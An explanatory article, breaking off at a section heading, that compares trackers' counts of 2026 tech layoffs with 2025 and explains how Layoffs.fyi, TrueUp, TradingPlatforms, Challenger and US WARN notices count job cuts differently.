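# Tech layoffs in 2026 and how they passed the 2025 total by August

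## What was reported in August 2026

On 6 August 2026 Layoffs.fyi, a website that lists job cuts at technology companies worldwide, showed that 264 companies had laid off 125,759 tech workers since 1 January. For the whole of 2025 it showed 122,606 layoffs at 278 companies. The 2026 total was already 3,153 higher, or about 2.6 per cent, with almost five months of the year left. IBTimes UK ran the comparison as a headline two days later, in *Tech Layoffs in 2026 Already Beat Last Year's Total* (2026), and outlets in China and India carried it within a month.

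Layoffs.fyi is a *tracker*, meaning a website or firm that adds up reported layoffs. Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, began it in 2020 during the pandemic to help people who had lost their jobs find companies that were hiring. He lists a layoff only if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or it has been verified some other way. He thinks the totals are probably too low because many layoffs never reach the press.

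The 2026 total passed the 2025 total some days before 6 August. Notebookcheck's *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026), dated 2 August, gave a figure of more than 124,000 for the first seven months. Many reports nevertheless tied the milestone to cuts at the property site Zillow, the online marketplace Etsy, TikTok and Google in the first week of August. AlgeriaTech (2026), for example, described that week as the one that pushed the year past 2025. But Zillow announced its cut on 4 August, and Etsy and TikTok followed on the 5th, so these companies added roughly a thousand people to a total that was already higher than last year's.

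Other outlets gave much larger figures from different trackers. AlgeriaTech reported TrueUp's count of 174,721 alongside the Layoffs.fyi number, while IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) reported 163,427 from the firm TradingPlatforms. In October, Gonzales's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026) put the number of affected workers at 196,000, which is far more consistent with TrueUp's series than with Lee's.

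None of these figures is comparable to the 122,606 for 2025, because the other trackers also have much higher totals for that year. TrueUp's 2025 total was 245,953, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026). IT Edge News (2026) reported in August that, by TradingPlatforms' count, layoffs in 2026 were on track to pass a 2025 total of 246,000 but had not yet done so.

### The yearly totals since 2022

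The year that 2026 overtook was a low one. These are the Layoffs.fyi totals, with the average worked out from them:

| Year | People laid off | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 165,269 | about 1,060 | 156 |
| 2023 | more than 262,600 | 1,186 | 221 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 278 | 441 |
| 2026, to 6 August | 125,759 | 264 | 476 |

Sources give two different totals for 2022. *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster* (Morris, 2023) gave 153,160 three days after the year ended. *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (Semjonova, 2026) gives 165,269, about 8 per cent more, presumably because reports of 2022 layoffs kept arriving after New Year. The 2023 total, from Fortune (2024), is also an early count, published on 11 January 2024. It may have been revised since, but it is some 97,000 above the next highest year,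 so a revision of the usual size would not change its rank.

In *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026) relate Lee's explanation of the peak, which starts with the pandemic. People turned to the internet for work, shopping and socializing, and tech firms hired heavily from late 2020 through 2021 to meet demand. Low interest rates made it cheap to raise money for growth. Both trends reversed in early 2022. Startups made most of the cuts at first, and larger companies joined them in late 2022 and early 2023. Fortune noted that the number of people laid off peaked in the first quarter of 2023 and fell steadily through the rest of that year.

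AlgeriaTech described 2026 as already "the worst year on record for the sector", but this is wrong on the Layoffs.fyi numbers, which put the year's total by 6 August at less than half that of 2023. Semjonova was more careful, judging that 2026 would probably not be the worst year since 2022 but could pass 2024 and perhaps 2022 itself.

IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) reported that fewer firms were cutting jobs but that each cut more, an average of 476 people against 441 the year before. AlgeriaTech took the same figure as a sign that layoffs had become smaller and more frequent, but the table shows that the average has risen every year since 2022. The average is a poor guide to the typical company, however, because a few very large employers, above all Oracle, Amazon and Dell, raise it.

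Several reports also carried a forecast of about 210,000 layoffs for the full year. It extrapolates from the average of 577 a day (125,759 people in 218 days), but the pace had slowed. Semjonova wrote that the total had passed 100,000 two months earlier, so there were about 20,000 layoffs a month in the first five months and about 13,000 a month in the next two. At the slower rate, the year would end with a little under 190,000. Either total would put 2026 above 2022 and well below 2023.

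The total stood at 126,305 a week after the milestone, according to *截至今年8月，科技行业裁员12.6万人已超去年全年* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 that also mentioned new cuts at Salesforce, LinkedIn and the security firm Rapid7. The total then fell. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), updated on 2 September, gave 123,305 people at 289 companies. That was 25 more companies than on 6 August but 2,454 fewer people, so the tracking site must have lowered or removed some earlier entries. The lead over 2025 had shrunk to 699 people.

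The 2025 total has also changed. In March 2026, TBS's *Global tech companies with the highest layoffs* (2026) put it at 124,201 layoffs at 271 companies, while Helhoski and VanderKnyff put it at 122,549 at 257 companies. If the March figure had still stood in September, the 2026 total would have been about 900 below it.

### Layoffs, headcount and spending

A *layoff*, usually called redundancy in the UK, is a dismissal because the employer is cutting jobs, not because of anything the worker did. *Attrition* is the reduction in staff when people resign or retire and the employer does not replace them. *Net headcount change* is the difference between a company's staff numbers on two dates, after all hiring, layoffs and attrition.

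Suppose a firm starts the year with 1,000 employees, lays off 100, loses 50 to resignation and hires 80. It ends the year with 1,000 − 100 − 50 + 80 = 930 employees, a net headcount change of minus 70. A tracker would correctly count 100 layoffs, and the firm's annual report would correctly show 70 fewer employees.

A firm can also grow despite layoffs or shrink without them. If the same firm had hired 200 people instead of 80, it would have grown to 1,050 employees by the end of the year, and the tracker would still show 100 layoffs. If it had laid off and hired nobody, the 50 resignations would have reduced it to 950 employees, and it would not have appeared on a tracker. A layoff total alone therefore cannot establish whether fewer people work in the tech industry or whether jobs are safe.

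*Announced job cuts* are cuts that an employer says it plans. They may take effect later, in part or not at all. On 23 April 2026, for example, Meta said it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and close 6,000 open roles. The 8,000 jobs count as announced cuts from that day, regardless of when the employees left. The 6,000 open roles do not belong in a count of layoffs because closing them put nobody out of work, although it does reduce the number of people Meta would otherwise have employed.

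The date of a large announcement can determine whether one year's total passes another's. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more on 28 January 2026. A tracker that dates cuts by their announcement counts the January round in 2026. Had Amazon announced that round a month earlier, 2025 would have ended near 138,600 and the 2026 total on 6 August would have been about 109,800. The 2026 total would not have passed the 2025 total by then, even though the same number of people would have lost their jobs.

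Companies report their results by *fiscal year*, a twelve-month period that often differs from the calendar year. Oracle's runs from June to May, so a layoff there in September 2025 and another in March 2026 fall in the same fiscal year, though a tracker counts them in different calendar years. The staff numbers in Oracle's annual report therefore can't be used to check a calendar-year total directly.

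*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies now means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Notebookcheck reported that Meta and Amazon had both raised their 2026 capital expenditure forecasts into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Oracle expected to put $90 billion into AI in its next fiscal year. Wages are usually counted separately, but they come out of the same company's cash, so a firm can cut staff to help pay for AI equipment even if no AI system has taken over any of their work.

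### Three questions for the evidence

The August claim does not settle whether the 2026 total passed the 2025 total, which companies cut the jobs, or why.

Whether layoffs in 2026 passed the 2025 total depends on which count is used and how reliable it is. The lead of 3,153 in August and 699 in September is small compared with the revisions Lee's site has made to its own figures, and the larger trackers put the 2025 total twice as high. For each company that cut jobs, a press-based list gives one number, often a rounded one from an announcement or a news report. Readers can compare that number with the staff figures that the biggest employers file with regulators.

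The reports disagree most about the reasons. IT之家 blamed AI models that let managers produce barely adequate code without developers. Notebookcheck also mentioned overhiring during the pandemic and the removal of bureaucracy, and Free Press Journal added cost control and reorganisation. The TradingPlatforms report that IANS covered found that AI was cited as a factor in 91,215 of the 163,427 layoffs it counted. That figure counts stated reasons, and employers may have motives for citing AI, or for not mentioning it, that have little to do with how the work gets done.

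## Why the trackers' totals differ

In mid-August 2026, Layoffs.fyi had counted 126,488 tech layoffs for the year, TradingPlatforms 164,864 and TrueUp 174,721. The 2026 total had passed the 2025 total only on the Layoffs.fyi count. All three trackers cover technology companies worldwide. Much of the gap comes from differences in which employers they count as tech companies and how many layoffs they record for a few very large ones.

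### Where the figures come from

Roger Lee links every entry on Layoffs.fyi to its source. He leaves out rumours and, according to the site's methodology note, puts accuracy before completeness because the information is sensitive. Since March 2020 he has recorded more than 4,400 layoffs at more than 2,900 companies.

TrueUp, a job search platform, keeps its own list. Gonzales notes that its total includes cuts that companies have announced but not completed, and that it covers more than technical jobs. A recruiter laid off by a software company therefore counts the same as a programmer. Index.dev (2026) gives 783 layoffs affecting 245,953 people in 2025, which matches TrueUp's total for the year, while Lee listed only 278 companies. The 783 and 278 are not directly comparable, because a company that cut staff three times could account for three of the 783 layoffs. But repeat rounds cannot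 fully explain the gap, because TrueUp's count of people is also twice as high as Lee's.

SkillSyncer draws on company announcements, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, LinkedIn, and news outlets such as Bloomberg and Reuters. Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026) gave SkillSyncer's total for the first four months of the year as 100,443 people in 155 layoffs. But the same article lists 28,683 for January, 20,138 for February and 49,802 for March, which leaves only 1,820 for April, a month in which TrueUp counted about 18,600. SkillSyncer's total almost certainly dates from the first days of April rather than the end of the month.

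RationalFX, a UK financial services company, and TradingPlatforms, a UK firm that connects customers with brokers, compiled their totals largely from other people's lists. According to Digital Journal (2026), RationalFX used TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi, the technology news site TechCrunch and WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to give before mass layoffs. HR Dive (2026) names the same sources for TradingPlatforms. One layoff can appear in all four with a different number in each, so the compilers have to recognise duplicates and choose a figure.

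TradingPlatforms and RationalFX may be publishing the same series. In August TradingPlatforms compared the current pace of layoffs with an earlier average of 873 a day. RationalFX had counted 78,557 layoffs in the first quarter, according to Ben's Bites' *RationalFX* (2026). Over 90 days, that is also about 873 a day.

RationalFX put the 2025 total at 244,851, according to Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*. That is within half a per cent of TrueUp's 245,953, but TrueUp was one of RationalFX's sources, so the agreement does little to confirm TrueUp's number.

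### Which employers count as tech

"Tech" is a loose category on all these lists. Lee's entries for 2026 include the carmaker Lucid Motors, the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson and the Indian food delivery company Zomato, as Free Press Journal reported. The largest subsectors in TradingPlatforms' total in early August were cloud and subscription software with 37,492 layoffs, e-commerce with 22,633, IT services with 16,756 and social media with 13,592, according to IANS.

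IT services account for a large part of the difference between TradingPlatforms and Layoffs.fyi. In its mid-August report on the TradingPlatforms figures, IT Edge News (2026) put layoffs at the consulting and outsourcing firm Cognizant at 15,000. That would make Cognizant the third-largest entry on Layoffs.fyi, but Free Press Journal's ranking of the site's largest entries shows none between Amazon at 17,267 and Dell at 11,000. Cognizant alone would explain almost two-fifths of the 38,376-layoff difference between the two totals.

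TradingPlatforms assigns each layoff to the country where the employer has its headquarters. US companies made 133,853 of the 164,864 cuts, or 81.2 per cent, followed by Australian companies with 4,561 and Israeli ones with 4,434. The US total can therefore include people who worked in other countries. Free Press Journal reported that Oracle was laying off about 3,000 people in India in September, and all of them would count as US layoffs under this method.

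### What number goes on the list

Companies often announce a cut as a percentage of staff, such as 10 per cent. SkillSyncer leaves such a cut out of its total, however large the company, unless a number of people is also reported. Lee's methodology note has no rule for these cases, and the reports on TrueUp do not mention one.

TradingPlatforms accepts approximate numbers, so its totals can look more exact than they are. IT Edge News' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13,000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026) breaks down its total of 13,308 for enterprise software companies: 11,792 layoffs at US companies, 660 at Israeli ones, 456 at European ones and 400 at Canadian ones. The Canadian figure is OpenText's cut of "roughly 400" people, around 2 per cent of its staff. Most of the Israeli figure is from Monday.com, which planned to cut about 620 people, or around 20 per cent of its workforce.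 ServiceNow, which TradingPlatforms also counts as an enterprise software company, gave only an upper limit of 1,000.

TradingPlatforms' figure for Israel is also inconsistent with its own headquarters rule. The two Israeli companies, Monday.com and Darrow, cut 620 and 60 jobs respectively, so the total under that rule should be 680. The published total is 660, which implies that the compilers counted only the 40 jobs Darrow cut in Israel.

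Errors of this size are small compared with the differences over the largest employers. In September, Layoffs.fyi listed close to 21,000 job cuts at Oracle, while SkillSyncer's figure is 30,254. The gap of about 9,000 is roughly thirteen times the 699 by which 2026 led 2025 on Lee's count in September.

The trackers' totals differ even over the same three months. In the first quarter, RationalFX counted 78,557 layoffs, SkillSyncer counted 98,623, and TrueUp counted about 101,000, calculated from the monthly numbers in CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). TrueUp put Oracle's layoffs at 30,000, while TradingPlatforms put them at just over 25,000 in April, according to Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026). If RationalFX used the same Oracle figure as TradingPlatforms, that explains about 5,000 of the roughly 22,000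 difference between RationalFX's total and TrueUp's.

### Which year a cut belongs to

The trackers generally date a cut by its announcement. TrueUp's April figure included the layoffs that Meta announced that month, and RationalFX's 2025 report covered announcements made since the start of that year. Announcement dates are practical to use because companies publicise their plans more often than they confirm when the last person left. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) also counts announced plans, but it covers all industries and only US-based employers.

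The method puts some later job losses into 2026. PayPal planned to eliminate around 20 per cent of its nearly 24,000 jobs over three years, according to IBS Intelligence. That is about 4,800 jobs, or 1,600 a year if PayPal spreads them evenly. Lee lists PayPal at 4,000 or more for 2026, so he appears to have entered most or all of the plan at once. If so, the PayPal employees who leave in 2027 and 2028 will not appear in those years' totals. Some of them may resign before they are laid off.

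Cuts that a company discloses only after making them cause the opposite problem, and Dell's are an example.

### Each tracker against its own 2025 total

These are the latest reported totals for 2026, each beside the same tracker's total for 2025:

| Tracker | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Date of 2026 figure | 2026 as share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | 122,606 | 123,305 | 2 September | 101% |
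| TrueUp | 245,953 | 196,349 | 23 October | 80% |
| TradingPlatforms | about 245,000 or 246,000 | 164,864 | 12 August | 67% |
| RationalFX | 244,851 | 78,557 | 31 March | 32% |
| SkillSyncer | not reported | 100,443 | early April | – |

TradingPlatforms may have taken its 2025 figure from other trackers. In July it compared 2026 with a 2025 total of 245,000, which is RationalFX's number rounded, and in August it used 246,000, which is TrueUp's number.

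When the August headlines appeared, TrueUp's count for 2026 was still about 71,000 short of its 2025 total. This did not contradict Lee's count, because the gap between the two trackers had narrowed. In 2025 TrueUp counted twice as many layoffs as Lee, but by mid-August 2026 it had counted only 38 per cent more. Lee's count rose from 336 people a day in 2025 to 548 a day in 2026, while the difference between TrueUp's count and Lee's fell from about 338 a day to about 210.

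The most likely reason is that big employers, whose layoffs are widely reported, made a larger share of the cuts in 2026. Lee and TrueUp both list Oracle, Amazon and Meta. The smaller layoffs that only TrueUp counts seem to have become less common. If so, the claim that 2026 layoffs had passed the 2025 total by August was true of the companies Lee follows, but not of the wider group TrueUp covers.

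### The 175,000 figure and the daily rates

Some articles mixed figures from the two trackers. .TECH's *Tech is shedding jobs faster than last year* (2026), a post by the business behind the .tech web domain, gave Lee's total of 126,488 layoffs at 274 companies and, in the same paragraph, a pace of 763 people a day, compared with 674 in 2025. At 763 a day, the 231 days from 1 January to 19 August would add up to about 176,000 layoffs, about 50,000 more than Lee's total.

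Both daily rates in the post are TrueUp's. Its 2025 total of 245,953 works out to 674 a day over 365 days. Its 2026 total of 174,721, which many reports round to 175,000, works out to 763 a day over 229 days, so it dates from 17 August. Lee's figures give 336 a day in 2025 (122,606 over 365 days) and 548 a day in 2026 (126,488 over 231 days). By Lee's count, the post therefore overstated the number of layoffs a day but understated the increase, which was 63 per cent rather than 13.

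A figure of about 205,000 has also circulated for 2026, but it matches none of the trackers' reported totals. The highest of those, from TrueUp, was 196,349 on 23 October. The 205,000 figure may have been a projection.

### Why the projections keep changing

The full-year forecasts all assume that layoffs will continue at the year's average daily rate so far. TradingPlatforms divided 164,864 layoffs by the 224 days to 12 August and got 736 a day. At that rate, the remaining 141 days would add 103,776 layoffs, for a total of 268,640, which the press reported as "almost 269,000". The same method applied to Lee's total gives the forecast of 210,000.

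The result depends heavily on the date of the calculation:

| Tracker | Date | Total so far | Average per day | Projected total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | 25 March | 59,121 | 704 | 257,000 |
| TrueUp | mid-May | 135,700 | about 1,000 | 367,000 |
| TradingPlatforms | 16 July | 156,975 | 797 | 291,000 |
| Layoffs.fyi | 6 August | 125,759 | 577 | 211,000 |
| TradingPlatforms | 12 August | 164,864 | 736 | 269,000 |
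| TrueUp | 17 August | 174,721 | 763 | 278,000 |
| Layoffs.fyi | 19 August | 126,488 | 548 | 200,000 |
| Layoffs.fyi | 2 September | 123,305 | 503 | 184,000 |
| TrueUp | 23 October | 196,349 | 663 | 242,000 |

The end dates of some counts can be worked out from the published rates. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) described 156,975 as the total for the first half of the year, but the full-year projection of 290,842 printed beside it fits a count of 197 days, which ends on 16 July. In March, IBTimes UK projected 265,000 for the full year from TrueUp's rate of 704 a day, although that rate gives only about 257,000.

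A single large layoff can push a projection up within days. TrueUp's total rose from 59,121 on about 25 March to roughly 101,000 at the end of the month, mostly because of Oracle's layoffs. The same calculation on 31 March would have projected about 410,000 layoffs for the year, because it extends the pace so far, including Oracle's cuts, over the remaining nine months.

A quiet period has the opposite effect, but more slowly. TradingPlatforms added only 7,889 layoffs between 16 July and 12 August, or 292 a day. At that rate, its count for 2026 would end at about 206,000, roughly 40,000 below the 2025 figure it was using. Early in August TradingPlatforms described layoffs as accelerating again after a quiet June and July, but about a week later its analyst Stanislava Savisheva said that the pace had slowed considerably and that another round at Oracle could raise the final figure sharply.

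A projection made during a lull can miss later layoffs, as happened at the end of 2025. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) reported about 184,000 layoffs up to 21 October that year, from the same four kinds of source that RationalFX used. At that average rate, the full-year total would have been about 228,000. RationalFX's total for the year was almost 17,000 higher, and Amazon's 14,000 cuts, announced at the end of October, would account for most of the difference.

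In late October, it was still unclear whether TrueUp's 2026 count would pass its 2025 total of 245,953. After 23 October, it needed another 49,605 layoffs in 69 days, or 719 a day. It had been adding about 323 a day since mid-August, and at that rate it would end the year at only about 219,000. But the 2025 composite grew by about 61,000 after 21 October, and similar growth in 2026 would take TrueUp past its 2025 total. TrueUp's October count was also about 12,000 higher than the composite had been a year earlier.

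### The Layoffs.fyi total after the headlines

Lee's total rose quickly in the spring and slowly in August. Helhoski and VanderKnyff, who use his yearly totals, reported more than 92,000 layoffs at roughly 98 companies by 23 April. They do not name the tracker for that figure, but it fits his series. By 19 August the list had grown by 176 companies and about 34,500 people. That is an average of fewer than 200 layoffs per added company, compared with about 940 for the first 98. The true average for the added companies is probably lower still, since some of the increase came from new rounds at companies already on the list.

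The total grew by 729 people between 6 and 19 August, or 56 a day, while news sites were reporting that 2026 had overtaken 2025. It would have had to grow by more than 620 a day from then on to reach 210,000 by the end of December.

Within two weeks, Lee revised the total down. It fell by 3,183 from its 19 August level to 123,305, but he probably removed more layoffs than that, because he also added 15 companies over the same period. A correction to one large employer's figure, such as Oracle's, would be enough to explain the drop.

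The lower total comes from a single Free Press Journal report and is exactly 3,000 below the 126,305 that Lee's site showed on 13 August. It may be a copying error, but the count of 289 companies was new, which suggests that the reporter had taken fresh figures from the site.

The latest total reported for Layoffs.fyi is 123,305, but autumn layoffs probably widened 2026's lead over 2025. Gonzales reported October layoffs at eBay, Netflix and the games company Electronic Arts. The Indian business channel NDTV Profit put the month's total at more than 5,000, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). That tally mixes plans, press reports and tracker entries, and Lee might not accept all of it. But if he added even half, 2026's lead in his count would have grown from 699 to more than 3,000 by the end of October, unless he also lowered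 older entries again.

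## What US announcements and legal notices show

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. It also publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. By this count too, tech cuts in 2026 passed the 2025 total in August. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) put technology cuts for all of 2025 at 154,445. Its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) put the 2026 total through the end of August at 155,126, which is 681 more.

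Challenger, Gray & Christmas' count passed its 2025 total slightly later than the Layoffs.fyi count did. The firm's *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), released on 6 August, gave a technology total of 149,023, still 5,422 short of the 2025 figure. Layoffs.fyi showed 2026 ahead by 3,153 that day.

The lead has since grown. Blumenfeld, who writes the firm's reports, put technology job cuts through November at 178,450, up 16 per cent from 153,536 in the same period of 2025. That was already 24,005 more than in all of 2025.

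### How Challenger compiles the count

The firm draws on several kinds of source, although CME Group (2026), which runs US futures exchanges, describes the count as based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. The firm took Dell's cuts from the company's annual filing, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026). In July it included 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, after the nurses' union publicised them.

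Layoffs are harder to count when a company doesn't say how many jobs it is cutting. Oracle began layoffs in late March without releasing a total. Challenger counted 52,050 technology job cuts in the first quarter, while TrueUp counted about 101,000. By mid-August the gap between them had shrunk from about 49,000 to about 20,000. TrueUp had put Oracle's layoffs at 30,000 in March, so Challenger probably added Oracle's cuts in April or May.

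Challenger records the number of cuts an employer announces, even if they will take years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had the most cuts of any state. Much of November's 71 per cent rise in cuts across all industries may therefore come from jobs that will still exist in 2027.

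CME Group notes that some announced cuts are to jobs that were unfilled or only planned. Employers also reverse some cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) recorded 5,656 rescinded layoffs and attempts to rehire people in government.

The count also includes people who leave voluntarily, which is not a layoff in the usual sense. Buyouts, in which an employer pays staff to resign, accounted for 10,419 cuts in all industries through August 2026, compared with 1,295 in all of 2025. If 700 of the 2026 buyouts were removed from the technology total, it would not have passed the 2025 figure by August. It would still have done so in September, when 10,799 more technology cuts brought the total to 165,925. That total would exceed the 2025 figure even if all 10,419 buyouts had been at tech companies and were subtracted.

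Unlike Lee, Challenger does not seem to have revised its technology figures during the year. Each new total equals the previous one plus the latest month's cuts. This makes the series easier to compare over time, but it also means that planned cuts can stay in the total after an employer abandons them.

Some evidence suggests that announcements do lead to layoffs. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) compared Challenger's quarterly figures with the government's survey of actual layoffs, excluding the pandemic. It adjusted the announcements for seasonal swings, which Challenger does not do, and found that they helped predict later layoffs, a result significant at the 1 per cent level. But the test covered the whole economy, so it can't establish how many of the announced tech cuts took place.

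### What Challenger means by technology

Challenger assigns each employer to one of 30 industries, and its technology category is narrower than the trackers' definition of tech. Financial technology, electronics, telecommunications, media and carmaking each have their own category. Lucid Motors and Ericsson, both on Lee's list, would presumably count as automotive and telecommunications companies. Some outsourcing firms probably fall under services. But Amazon counts as technology, despite its shops and warehouses.

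The choice of category affects when 2026 overtook 2025. This table adds three neighbouring industries to technology:

| Industry | All of 2025 | 2026, through August |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 154,445 | 155,126 |
| Financial technology | 4,358 | 7,347 |
| Electronics | 9,530 | 5,541 |
| Telecommunications | 38,211 | 7,446 |
| All four | 206,544 | 175,460 |

At the end of August, the four industries together were still about 31,000 job cuts short of their 2025 total, mainly because telecommunications companies had cut so many jobs the year before. They have almost certainly passed it since. Technology and financial technology alone had reached 193,484 cuts by the end of November. Adding the other two industries' totals through August gives 206,471, which is 73 below the 2025 total and leaves out three months of electronics and telecommunications cuts.

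Challenger covers only US-based employers, but its technology total at the end of August was higher than the 123,305 that Layoffs.fyi showed worldwide on 2 September. Multi-year plans, buyouts, unfilled posts and smaller cuts missing from Layoffs.fyi could explain some of the difference.

Like TradingPlatforms' US figure, Challenger's technology total can include jobs abroad. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026) lists Amazon's January cut at the full 16,000, and Amazon employs office staff in many countries.

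### Technology cuts month by month

Most of the year's cuts came in the spring. The figures below are Challenger's. Those for April come from HR Dive (2026), and those for September and October come from *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (Taborda, 2026). The last column compares each running total with the total at the same point in 2025.

| Month of 2026 | Technology cuts | Total for the year | Change from 2025 |
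|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 22,291 | +198% |
| February | 11,039 | 33,330 | +51% |
| March | 18,720 | 52,050 | +40% |
| April | 33,361 | 85,411 | +33% |
| May | 38,242 | 123,653 | +66% |
| June | 15,503 | 139,156 | +83% |
| July | 9,867 | 149,023 | +67% |
| August | 6,103 | 155,126 | +52% |
| September | 10,799 | 165,925 | not reported |
| October | 5,576 | 171,501 | +21% |
| November | 6,949 | 178,450 | +16% |

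April and May account for 40 per cent of the eleven-month total. Technology cuts in May were the highest for any month since August 2024, when companies announced 39,563, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). Companies announced far fewer cuts over the summer. The headlines about 2026 overtaking 2025 appeared in August, which had fewer new tech cuts than any earlier month of the year, and October had fewer still.

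Tech companies have announced 16 per cent more job cuts so far in 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The entire increase comes from the first half of the year, and the lead over 2025 has been shrinking since June. From September to November, companies announced 23,324 cuts, less than half the 51,297 announced in the same months of 2025, including 14,000 at Amazon.

In Challenger's count, as on Layoffs.fyi, 2026's lead over 2025 depends on Amazon's round of layoffs falling in January. That round made up 72 per cent of the month's technology total, and the rest of the sector announced fewer cuts than in January 2025. If the round had come in December instead, Challenger's 2026 total would still have been about 8,000 behind 2025 at the end of November.

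### Why cuts fell in other industries

Employers in all industries announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November 2026, down 41 per cent from 1,170,821 in the same period of 2025. Technology accounted for 26 per cent of those cuts, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. Its share doubled mostly because other industries announced far fewer cuts.

Government accounts for more than half of the overall fall in job cuts. In 2025 Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce and its contracts. Nothing similar happened in 2026, and government cuts fell 92 per cent to 23,794. Cuts in retail and warehousing each fell 77 per cent, to 20,932 and 21,355 respectively. These three industries account for almost nine-tenths of the decline.

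Announced cuts outside government also fell, by about 22 per cent. Outside both government and technology, they fell 31 per cent. Tech was one of only nine industries where announced cuts rose in 2026. The others included food, insurance and transportation, where the parcel company UPS announced 30,000 cuts in January after reducing its work for Amazon.

The decline outside government grew from about 10 per cent through April to 15 per cent through August. Cuts were heavy in autumn 2025, with 153,074 in October alone, so a decline from 2025 became easier to show as 2026 went on.

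### When employers must file a WARN notice

WARN notices are more specific than announcements because they concern particular workplaces. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time staff, to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or site closure. The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. Many states publish the notices, and websites such as LayoffTracker compile them without adding press reports.

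Whether a layoff needs a notice depends mainly on how many people lose their jobs at one site within 30 days:

| Event at one site | Jobs lost that trigger a notice |
|---|---|
| The site or a unit within it closes | 50 or more |
| The site stays open | 500 or more |
| The site stays open and loses at least a third of its staff | 50 or more |

Part-time staff don't count towards these thresholds either. For this purpose, they include anyone who has worked for the employer for less than six of the previous 12 months, so a round that falls mainly on recent hires may need no notice. Rounds at the same site within 90 days count together unless they had separate causes, so an employer usually can't avoid the rule by splitting a layoff into smaller ones.

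Suppose a software company with offices in Texas and Colorado announces 1,000 layoffs:

- 400 people at an Austin office with 2,000 staff
- 120 people at a Denver office with 300 staff
- 80 people spread across small US offices, fewer than 50 at each
- 100 people who work from home in the US
- 300 people abroad

Only the Denver layoff clearly requires a federal notice, because it affects 40 per cent of the office. The Austin layoff is more than three times as large, but it affects fewer than 500 people and less than a third of the staff. WARN notices might therefore cover only 120 of the 1,000 layoffs that a tracker would count.

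The 100 home workers could change that result. Under the federal rules, staff who work away from a fixed site count toward the place they report to or receive their work from. But the rules were written with travelling workers in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to permanent home workers. If all 100 counted toward the Austin office, its layoff would reach 500 and also require a notice, raising the WARN total to 620.

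Some states have stricter laws. California requires notice when a covered workplace lays off 50 or more people, regardless of their share of the staff, so the Austin layoff would have required notice there. New York requires 90 days' notice and applies its law to employers with as few as 50 full-time staff in the state. Its notice form also includes a question about whether automation played a part. These differences make state totals hard to compare, and a company based in California will tend to have more of its layoffs on record than a similar one in Texas.

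The US WARN Act does not cover workers at sites abroad, so Oracle's September layoffs in India would not appear in any WARN notice. The notices also exclude people who accept a buyout, because the law does not treat a voluntary departure as a job loss.

The notices are better than Challenger's figures for locating job cuts. Challenger lists a cut by the location of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. In January it recorded 31,415 cuts in Georgia, where UPS is based, so it must have assigned nearly all of the company's 30,000 cuts to that state. Washington's total of 19,526 suggests it did the same with Amazon's 16,000. A WARN notice from Amazon in Washington would cover only the people who worked at, or reported to, its sites there.

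The date a layoff is counted can also differ from the date the job ends. Employers who give too little notice can owe workers up to 60 days' pay and benefits, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters and sudden, unforeseeable business losses. Tech companies often tell people to stop work immediately but keep them on the payroll until the 60-day notice period ends. Someone who receives notice in late November 2026 may therefore remain an employee until late January 2027, even though Challenger and the trackers will usually have counted the job in 2026.

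## Oracle, Amazon and Dell in their own filings

Oracle, Amazon and Dell account for about 49,000 of the 123,305 layoffs that Layoffs.fyi listed on 2 September 2026, or 40 per cent. Lee listed close to 21,000 at Oracle, 17,267 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell. Only the Amazon figure is a count of layoffs. The Oracle and Dell figures match the fall in each company's staff between one annual report and the next, so they are net headcount changes. Both cover fiscal years that began in 2025.

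US-listed companies file an annual report called a Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It gives the number of employees on a single date, but it doesn't have to show how many people the company laid off to reach that number.

### Oracle's staff by line of business

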